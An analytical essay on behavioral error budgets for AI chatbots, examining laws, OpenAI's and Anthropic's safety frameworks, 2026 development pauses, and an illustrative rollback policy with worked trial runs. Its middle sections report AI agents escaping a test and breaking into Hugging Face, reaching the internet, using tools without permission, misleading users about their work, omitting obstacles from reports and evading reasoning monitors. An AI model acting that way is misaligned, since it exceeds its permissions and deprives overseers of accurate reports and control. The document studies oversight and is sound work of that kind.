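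The Commission's procedure is too slow to replace a company's own rollback rule. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, whereas the Commission would have to collect evidence and hear from the company before it could compel it to act. The Commission's powers would matter more for a fault that a company declined to fix.

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives officials no power to withdraw a model. It is aimed at catastrophic risk, which OpenAI's framework summarizes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January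 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

California's act could still support a behavioral budget indirectly, because developers have to follow the framework they publish. If a company put a sycophancy limit in its framework, the attorney general might be able to penalize the company for ignoring it. That would make the commitment more credible, but it would also give the company's lawyers a reason to keep the limit out.

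Narrower state laws regulate what a chatbot says more directly. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide. Injured users can sue. New York requires operators of AI companions to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. A general-purpose assistant may fall outside these laws, depending on how people use it and how a court reads the definitions. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

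These laws can force an operator to add a safeguard or stop offering a particular service, and they apply to a single harmful exchange as well as to a pattern. None of them sets a permitted rate of bad replies or specifies when a company must return to an earlier model. A company that wants a rollback within hours has to give its own staff the authority to order one.

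## Do commitments to stop hold under commercial pressure?

A company can set a threshold, give someone the authority to enforce it, and still ignore it when a launch is at stake. If the company keeps to the threshold, it loses money immediately because the launch is late. If it breaks the threshold, it pays later, and only if someone finds out. Judged by money alone, the company gains from breaking its own rule when

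cost of delay > chance that someone finds out × cost to the company if they do.

Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and expects a new model to add 5% to that. Delaying the model six weeks to follow its own rule would cost about $115 million. If the company puts the chance of being caught breaking the rule at 10%, following it pays only if getting caught would cost more than $1.15 billion in fines, lost customers and departing staff. Harm to users barely affects this calculation because the company bears little of it.

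A rival's launch makes a delay more expensive, since customers who switch may not come back. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited rivals' behavior as a reason to loosen their commitments.

### How two companies loosened their commitments

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules on catastrophic risk, sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

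The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

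*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to the update. Several experts praised its clearer risk categories. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus said competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

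The clause is narrower than some of this criticism suggests, because OpenAI can't use it secretly and must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But its conditions get easier to meet as rivals' safeguards get weaker. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, a second source adds little to the overall risk. And if the rival blocks 40% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle lower its own rate from 95% to just above 40%. The least careful developer would then set the minimum for every developer with such a clause.

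The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The February 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

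Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

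Under the policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to make a strong safety case, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until it matches them. It promises no delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless.

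OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic has to delay only if it has evidence that its rivals are either careful or far behind. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, and this uncertainty tends to keep OpenAI's safeguards in place and to free Anthropic from having to delay.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi replies that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments,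 and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's argument is strong against a long pause by a single company, but much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, since a leading developer could wait that long and stay competitive. Every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. In Anthropic's favor, it changed the rule openly and, by its own account, before the situation it feared had arisen. Loosening a commitment in advance is better than breaking it on launch day, as with Google's service-level objectives.

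### Checks that companies skipped or disputed

A company can also leave a rule unchanged and decide that it doesn't apply. In the week that OpenAI published its new framework, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that the model was not a "frontier" model. This resembles the relabeling of launches as "flag flips" at Google.

There is weaker, second-hand evidence that OpenAI hurried its testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

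A better documented dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which in February 2026 became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts said OpenAI had not implemented the required safeguards against a model acting deceptively inside the company. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

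The framework partly supports both sides. Its description of the risk includes the phrase "in conjunction with", but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. A company that writes a rule, interprets it and benefits from the interpretation will probably resolve most such ambiguities in its own favor.

The disagreement was more serious in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports three policy specialists' view that the models appeared to meet the Critical definition, which should have halted their development. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the wording left room for doubt. One route to Critical requires working attacks "of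 all severity levels" on "many" well-defended systems, and the models might not have met that standard.

When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI didn't answer and said it was reviewing the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the incident, the company had paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It acted on the danger without saying whether its own rule required it to. A threshold that depends on words such as "many" is easier to argue about than a count of errors.

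### When companies did stop in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only some of these cases.

| Stop | What prompted it | Threshold fixed beforehand? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks after the July break-in | The incident, and rapid progress in its models | None published | Training resumed under tighter security |
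| OpenAI restricts work on Astra from 7 August | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Yes, published | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient by 1 September |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models on 20 September | An agent in training reached the internet | Only for the affected activity | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | Alignment tests | Apparently, but unpublished | OpenAI kept the base model for further training |
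| Anthropic delays its next model in November | Management's decision | None published | Training due to start in January |

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a published threshold having an effect. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in the unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing development of one of its own models over cyber risk.

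OpenAI continued training and tests on Astra that met its strictest security requirements, but put many other tasks on hold. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, once it had new safety requirements in place. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

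OpenAI measured the danger, wrote the standard for dealing with it and decided that it had met that standard. In its April 2025 framework, it said it expected to update its rules before any model became Critical. Yet on 18 August, when Astra was possibly already at that level, it was still planning the revision. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the document dated back to 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical.

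The two-week training pause is harder to attribute to a rule. OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra's results, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that the pause covered only one kind of training for models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

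OpenAI introduced a rule that resembles a rollback threshold. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI later replayed the July incident through the new monitors. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Under the 30-minute rule, staff would have stopped the agents with more than 29 hours to spare. Because this was OpenAI's own test of a known incident, it doesn't show how the system will handle a new kind of attack.

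A real incident tested the rule on 20 September, when OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. If the monitors raised a highest-priority alarm, as seems likely, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The August rule covers only the activity that set off the alarm, so the much wider halt was management's decision.

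During the pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. The company fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI didn't publish its account until 23 October, so outsiders couldn't use it to judge whether the company was ready to resume.

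OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant to behavioral error budgets because it was based on how the model behaved. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, reports that it canceled the release after internal testing. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and persist through obstacles.

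Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Wired and Ars Technica, describes a new ChatGPT model that OpenAI decided not to release. The model sometimes tried to use tools it had no permission to use, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its permissions.

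Jain's explanation suggests that OpenAI had a limit before the decision, though it may have set that limit after seeing the results. Withholding the model was also easier than a rollback would have been, because no customer had it yet and OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra and could train the rejected model further.

OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Misleading reports were one of the reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. The new model may well be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but without a published limit, readers can't tell whether OpenAI improved the model or accepted a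 lower standard.

Anthropic said in mid-August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 30 November, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he was postponing the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

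Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to meet higher standards for security and alignment, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. The delay was voluntary and came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It shows that managers can stop without a binding rule, but not that they would do so when a rival was about to overtake them.

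### What stopping cost

OpenAI says its August security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activities. In a post relayed by the Greek technology site InfoCom (*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026), it also says that it paused despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

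Continuing can also hurt a company, because staff may leave over safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone, although Axios doesn't say why. The threat of departures gives a company a reason to keep to its thresholds, and staff can leave within days, long before a regulator could act.

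Investors may also be less hostile to a delay than managers fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its pause. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). One day's rise is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons, and shareholders might react differently to a second delay or to a rival's better model.

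All these stops concerned models that might attack computer systems, evade control or exceed their permissions. Companies had strong reasons to act because such failures can lead to lawsuits and government intervention. They face much less pressure to stop a flattering chatbot, which may bring in more revenue, so a commitment on sycophancy would probably hold less well than these cases suggest.

It is also hard to say how often ordinary software companies enforce their release freezes. The survey by Google and O'Reilly counted the companies that used service-level objectives, which doesn't show how many had ever stopped a release because of one.

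### Making a threshold harder to override

Outsiders are more likely to notice a violation when the threshold is public. Critics could compare the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's framework within days because OpenAI had published it. Violations of a vague rule are harder to spot, which gives a company that expects criticism a reason to keep its rules vague. A numerical limit is more useful if the company also publishes the test and the score.

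Public records of exceptions also help. OpenAI's competitor clause requires an announcement, and Anthropic needs the approval of its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when it justifies going ahead mainly by comparing itself with riskier rivals. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and records when it meets or changes them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it set a goal in February for finding ways around its own safeguards, due by 1 January 2027, and declared it complete in October. Outsiders can see the original wording and the date of any change. But these are goals, not hard commitments, and Anthropic itself decides whether it has met them.

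Outside evaluators can find problems that a company's own staff miss. In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Evaluators would have more influence if a company could not resume work until they had checked its fixes.

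Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to publish comments, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits significant information.

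Anthropic also commissions an audit about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. The audit could catch a missing signature on a release but not a badly chosen limit. The policy also requires the company to share unredacted risk reports with most of its staff, so employees can notice a broken rule even when outsiders can't. The company may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

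For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the European Union's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. If keeping the rule meant a delay that costs $115 million, a fine that large would make it worth keeping as long as the chance of being fined were above about 19%. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so even a certain fine for a single violation would be far less than the cost of the delay. Neither law clearly covers ordinary flattery.

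A rule that binds every company would make delay itself less of a commercial disadvantage, because rivals would have to stop too. Amodei's November essay proposes one. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess risks before they train a new model, accept independent testing and give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Regulators could block a release, and even training, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

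Hours later, OpenAI proposed common standards that it said would keep more cautious companies from falling behind competitors, but it did not say how anyone would enforce them. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because the company calculates them with its own internal code.

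## What would a complete policy look like?

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that sends 100 million replies a day to 35 million weekly users, or about 20 a week to each. Its error rates are also imaginary unless a source is named. Tipton and Bramley advise teams to keep the reasons for their numbers out of the policy, so the policy comes first here and the reasons follow.

### Illustration: a one-page policy

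*Approved by the chief executive and the board's safety committee. Next review in three months.*

A release is any change to the weights, the system prompt, the surrounding code, the reasoning setting or the safety filters. New weights go to 1% of users for a week, then to 10% for a week, then to everyone except a random 1% of users, who keep the old version for eight more weeks as a holdback group. Other changes go to 1% of users for a day. At the 1% and 10% stages, an equally large random group on the old version serves as the control.

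| Behavior | Indicator | Objective | Window | Sample graded from each version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic advice | Share of personal-advice conversations that the judge flags as sycophantic | At most 10% | 30 days | 2,000 conversations a day |
| Harmful compliance | Share of replies that reviewers confirm as breaking the content policy | At most 0.1% (a 99.9% objective) | 30 days | 100,000 replies a day |
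| Over-refusal | Share of replies that the judge flags for refusing or diluting a harmless request | At most 0.6% | 30 days | The same 100,000 replies |
| Crisis conversations | Share of users with signs of crisis in a week who get a clearly unsafe reply, such as one endorsing a delusion | At most 6% | Four weeks | Up to 7,700 such users a week |
| Zero-tolerance events | Confirmed leaks of private data, encouragement of suicide, sexual content about children, or irreversible actions without permission | No budget | Each case as it happens | Every reply, through automatic filters, and every user report |

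| Behavior | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic advice | Canary alarm, or a 30-day rate above 10% | Withdraw the canary. After full release, roll back if the holdback group does better | Software for a canary, then the duty officer within 24 hours |
| Harmful compliance | Canary alarm, burn-rate alarm, or a 30-day rate above 0.1% | Same as above | Software for a canary, then the duty officer within one hour |
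| Over-refusal | Canary alarm, or a 30-day rate above 0.6% | Withdraw the canary. After full release, repair the current version | Software for a canary, then the head of product within a week |
| Crisis conversations | 10% canary clearly worse than its control, or a four-week rate above 6% | Roll back if the old version does better, otherwise add a safeguard | The duty officer, with a clinician, within 24 hours |
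| Zero-tolerance events | One confirmed case | Run the prompt 20 times on both versions. Roll back if only the new one fails, otherwise add a safeguard or switch off the feature | The duty officer, immediately |

The canary alarm goes off when the running score of a sequential test reaches 80. Before a full release, new weights must also measure below each limit by a safety margin. The duty officer is on the safety staff and does not report to the head of product.

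1. A measurement team outside the product group computes every figure and controls the judges. A missing figure counts as a failed one.
2. When a 30-day or four-week figure exceeds its limit, the company releases only security fixes and repairs until the figure is back within the limit.
3. The company may tighten a limit at any time. It may loosen one only at a quarterly review, and never during a breach or while a candidate is in testing.
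4. The head of product may override a sycophancy or over-refusal limit twice a year. Nobody may override the other limits.
5. Before an overridden release goes further, the company publishes the limit, the measured value and its margin of error, the reason, the name of the person who signed, and an expiry date no more than 30 days away. A written analysis follows.
6. At each review, the company lowers any limit on bad behavior that the service has met comfortably for two quarters. It reviews harmful compliance and over-refusal together.

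### Reasons for the numbers

Each limit starts from the current model's rate. Anthropic found Claude sycophantic in 9% of advice conversations, and the first limit rounds this to 10% to leave some room, as in Google's workbook. The next three rows use invented current rates of 0.05% for harmful compliance, 0.5% for over-refusal and 5% for crisis conversations.

The sycophancy and over-refusal limits apply to the rate at which the judge flags replies, which may differ from the true rate. Williams and colleagues likewise describe their misbehavior rates as outputs of a procedure that "may be imperfect". For harmful compliance, the judge's false alarms would far outnumber the real cases, so people read the flagged replies. If the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, they would read about 145 flagged replies a day from each version.

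The 0.1% limit allows 3 million harmful replies in 30 days, which is disturbing even though the worst cases fall under the last row. The limit is this loose partly because a 0.01% limit would need about ten times as much grading. The company normally uses half of this budget, as does the service in Tipton and Bramley's scenarios.

The company needs both a fixed limit and a comparison between the canary and the control. Google warns that a bad canary can also make the control worse, in which case the comparison shows little difference, and recommends checking absolute objectives too. The fixed limit also stops a slow decline across releases.

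The company chose sample sizes that let the canary alarm detect a 20% rise in sycophantic advice or over-refusal and a doubling of harmful compliance. A change of that size triggers the alarm in about 2.7 days for sycophancy, one day for over-refusal and 14 hours for harm. A one-day canary will miss many moderate rises in sycophancy, so new weights get two weeks. The alarm threshold is 80 instead of 20 because the company tests four behaviors, and the higher threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm in a release near 5%.

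By the end of the second week, the team has graded 28,000 advice conversations from the new version. At a 10% rate, the standard error is about 0.18 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.645 gives a margin of 0.3 points, so the new version's measured rate must be below 9.7% to pass.

The company needs the 10% stage to evaluate crisis conversations because the 1% stage includes too few of them. If OpenAI's estimates for psychosis, mania and suicidal intent held for this chatbot, about 77,000 people a week would show signs of crisis, ignoring overlap between the categories. A 1% canary would include about 770 of them, and a 10% canary about 7,700. With 7,700 people in each group, the company can usually detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to about 6.2%.

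Most windows are 30 days long because Google's burn-rate alarms are based on that period, but the team counts crisis conversations in whole weeks. Running a prompt 20 times is enough to separate a frequent fault from a rare one. If the old version never fails in 20 runs, the rule of three puts its failure rate on that prompt below about 15%.

The number of overrides also comes from a calculation. A company that makes 50 releases a year, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, would wrongly stop about 2.5 of them. Two overrides roughly cover those mistakes, though nothing prevents the head of product from using them for releases that really are worse.

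### Reasons for the rules

The measurement team has to be inside the company because, as OpenAI notes in a post on outside auditing, real conversations are private and laboratories usually can't share them with independent researchers. An auditor could still visit each quarter and regrade a random sample. The policy should also state whose conversations it counts, because even the company's own figures won't cover everyone. OpenAI's simulations, for example, left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, and people who had not allowed the company to use their data.

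The team should also exclude replies to the company's own testers. Thurgood makes a similar exception for load tests and penetration testers, because the errors they cause can use up a budget without affecting any customer. Attacks by outsiders should still count, since the chatbot has to withstand them.

*Example SLO Document* (Thurgood, 2018) names an author, reviewers and an approver, and schedules a review of the objectives about a year after approval. A chatbot company could release five new models in a year, so it needs a shorter interval, such as three months. People who dislike a limit could then wait for the next review instead of arguing about it during a breach.

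### Trial run: a flattering update

Tipton and Bramley recommend "war-gaming" a policy, or working through imaginary incidents to find gaps. Suppose an update like OpenAI's in April 2025 raises the share of advice conversations that are sycophantic from 9% to 13.5%, while ratings and return visits improve.

On average, the sycophancy score reaches 80 after about 1,400 graded conversations in each group, which takes 17 hours at 2,000 a day. A canary that starts at 9 AM on Monday therefore ends around 2 AM on Tuesday. At most 1% of users have had the new version. The better ratings don't affect the result because the policy has no engagement indicator.

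An update that causes a smaller rise, to 9.9%, would usually pass the comparison. But the fixed limit also requires it to measure below 9.7%, and it has only about a one in seven chance of doing so. Without the fixed limit, the company could release several such updates in a row.

All this depends on the judge's definition of sycophancy. If it were too narrow to cover this kind of flattery, the measured rate would stay at 9% and the update would reach everyone.

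### Trial run: a bad prompt edit

Suppose someone edits the system prompt late at night and half of all replies become harmful, a more extreme version of what happened with Grok in 2025. With a 99.9% objective, the burn rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500. A full 30-day budget would run out in about 86 minutes (43,200 minutes ÷ 500).

If the edit goes through a 1% canary, only about 350 bad replies go out each minute. But they add just 0.5 percentage points to the error rate of the whole service, which brings the total burn rate to about 5.5. Google's urgent alarms need burn rates of 14.4 and 6, so neither goes off. The company therefore has to compute the canary's burn rate separately. The alarm then goes off within two minutes, after about 700 bad replies.

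If the editor bypasses the canary, the alarm goes off just as fast, but the duty officer has an hour to decide. By the end of that hour, the chatbot has sent about 2.1 million harmful replies and used 71% of its error budget, so the deadline in the table is far too long for this case.

A better rule would let software restore the last approved prompt when a fault is this severe. The cutoff can be 20% of the budget, the level at which Thurgood's policy requires a postmortem. A burn rate of 144 uses 20% in an hour, so the software should act if the judge, which normally flags about 0.15% of replies, flags more than 14.4% over five minutes. If restoring the prompt takes five minutes, the bad edit stays live for about seven minutes and uses 8% of the budget. That is too little to require a postmortem under Thurgood's policy, so the company should also require one after every automatic rollback.

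### Trial run: a slow rise in harm

Suppose a new model saves more notes about its users, and people who confide in it every day gradually get worse replies. Among users with signs of crisis, the share who get a clearly unsafe reply stays at 5% for their first two weeks with the model, then rises by one percentage point a week. If the rise comes entirely from those who confide in it daily, and they make up a fifth of this group, their own rate rises by five points a week.

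When the canary ends, nobody in it has had the model for more than two weeks, so the rate is still 5% and the model passes. The table shows what happens after full release, excluding the few users who got the model earlier.

| Week after full release | Rate that week | Average over the last four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 5.25% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.75% |
| 5 | 8% | 6.5% |

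The four-week figure passes the 6% limit in the fifth week, seven weeks after the canary began. By then, there have been about 4,600 more cases than there would have been at 5%, counting each person in crisis once for every week in which they get an unsafe reply. The rate among heavy users has risen from 5% to 20%. The harmful-compliance row would hardly change, because only about 2,300 more people than usual get an unsafe reply in the fifth week. Even if each of them got ten, those replies would be 0.003% of the week's total.

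To get an earlier warning, the company should keep reporting the canary group separately for as long as the holdback lasts. These users, who were in the 10% stage, received the model a week before everyone else, so their rate reaches 6% in the second week after full release, while the rate for everyone else is still 5%. With about 7,000 such people in this group, the difference would probably show up that week.

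This trial is an easy test of the policy because the harm appears in single replies and starts within weeks. The holdback would end too early to catch a harm that took six months to develop, and the indicator would never rise if every reply looked acceptable alone.

### False alarms

A judge update can look like a regression in the chatbot. Suppose the supplier updates the judge, and the new version counts some polite cautions as refusals, raising measured over-refusal from 0.5% to 0.65%. A canary comparison is safe, because the same judge grades both groups. But the 30-day figure passes 0.6% after 20 days, and rule 2 then freezes releases even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

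The team can prevent this by having the judge regrade the same 20,000 stored replies every day. If it flagged 100 of them yesterday and flags 130 today, only the judge can have changed. The company should also run its own fixed copy of the judge where it can. The judge will still have to change sometimes, because the company will refine its definitions.

When the company needs a new judge, the team should grade the last 30 days of replies with both the old and new judges. If the new one flags 0.65% where the old one flagged 0.5%, a limit of 0.6% becomes 0.6% × 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 0.78%. The new limit looks looser, so the company should publish both figures and convert the limit only when the service is within its limits. Otherwise, the company could easily get around rule 3 by changing judges.

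A news event can also set off the alarm by changing what people ask. Suppose 1% of replies normally concern violence, and 2% of those are harmful, compared with 0.03% of all others, so the overall rate of harmful replies is about 0.05%. After a bombing, many people ask how the attacker built the device, and the share of replies about violence rises to 5%. The overall rate rises to about 0.13%, a burn rate of 1.3, even though the model hasn't changed.

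This alarm is partly justified, because users are getting more than twice as many harmful replies. But the company should tighten the safeguard on that subject rather than roll back, since the holdback group's rate has risen just as much. Google describes a related mistake, in which engineers judge a 30-minute canary by errors per hour and blame the canary for a problem that happened before it started. The team should count only replies sent while the canary was running.

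News also affects tests before launch. OpenAI lists world events among the reasons past conversations may not match future ones, and finds that using the most recent conversations may reduce the mismatch.

### Which numbers are arbitrary

The policy's calculations are sound only if the starting values are right, and several of those values are guesses. Anthropic measured its 9% rate on its own chatbot with its own judge, so another company's rate could be much higher or lower. The 5% false-alarm rate is a convention. Nothing supports choosing an eight-week holdback over a twelve-week one, or a 24-hour deadline over a 12-hour one.

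The limit on crisis conversations has the least support of any number in the table. OpenAI has reported that its failures in such conversations fell by 65% to 80%, but it has not published the rates. Clinicians disagree about such replies often enough that changing the reviewers could move a 5% failure rate well past the 6% limit. The detector will also wrongly flag some people, which adds uncertainty. If half of the people flagged were not in crisis and got no unsafe replies, a measured 5% would mean a 10% failure rate among those in crisis.

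A developer could replace many of the guesses with measurements of its own service. It could start by giving both groups in a canary the same version and repeating this over a few months. That would show how often the alarms go off for nothing and how much each rate varies from week to week. Google recommends setting canary parameters from the results of past canaries instead of hypothetical worst cases. A company that has kept its old models, including one it had to withdraw, could run them on stored conversations and check which models the limits would have stopped. This would reveal large regressions but couldn't settle whether a rise of 20% is real, since OpenAI's simulations were off by a median factor of 1.5.

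Smaller developers would also need different windows. A service with 100,000 replies a day and the same usage patterns would have about 77 people in crisis each week, so five unsafe replies to different people would exceed the 6% limit. Google suggests that services with little traffic use artificial requests, combine related services or lengthen the window, but warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures of real ones. For crisis conversations, the developer could use a three-month window, which would include about 1,000 people, and have staff read every flagged case.

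The hardest number to set is the size of change that matters. The canary alarm looks for a 20% rise in sycophantic advice because a rise that size is practical to detect, but nobody has shown that it does noticeable damage. After a few months, the company could ask people in the holdback group and people on the new version whether they regret decisions they discussed with the chatbot. If the answers differ little, the company could tolerate a larger rise and stop fewer releases. If they differ a lot, the 10% limit is too loose.
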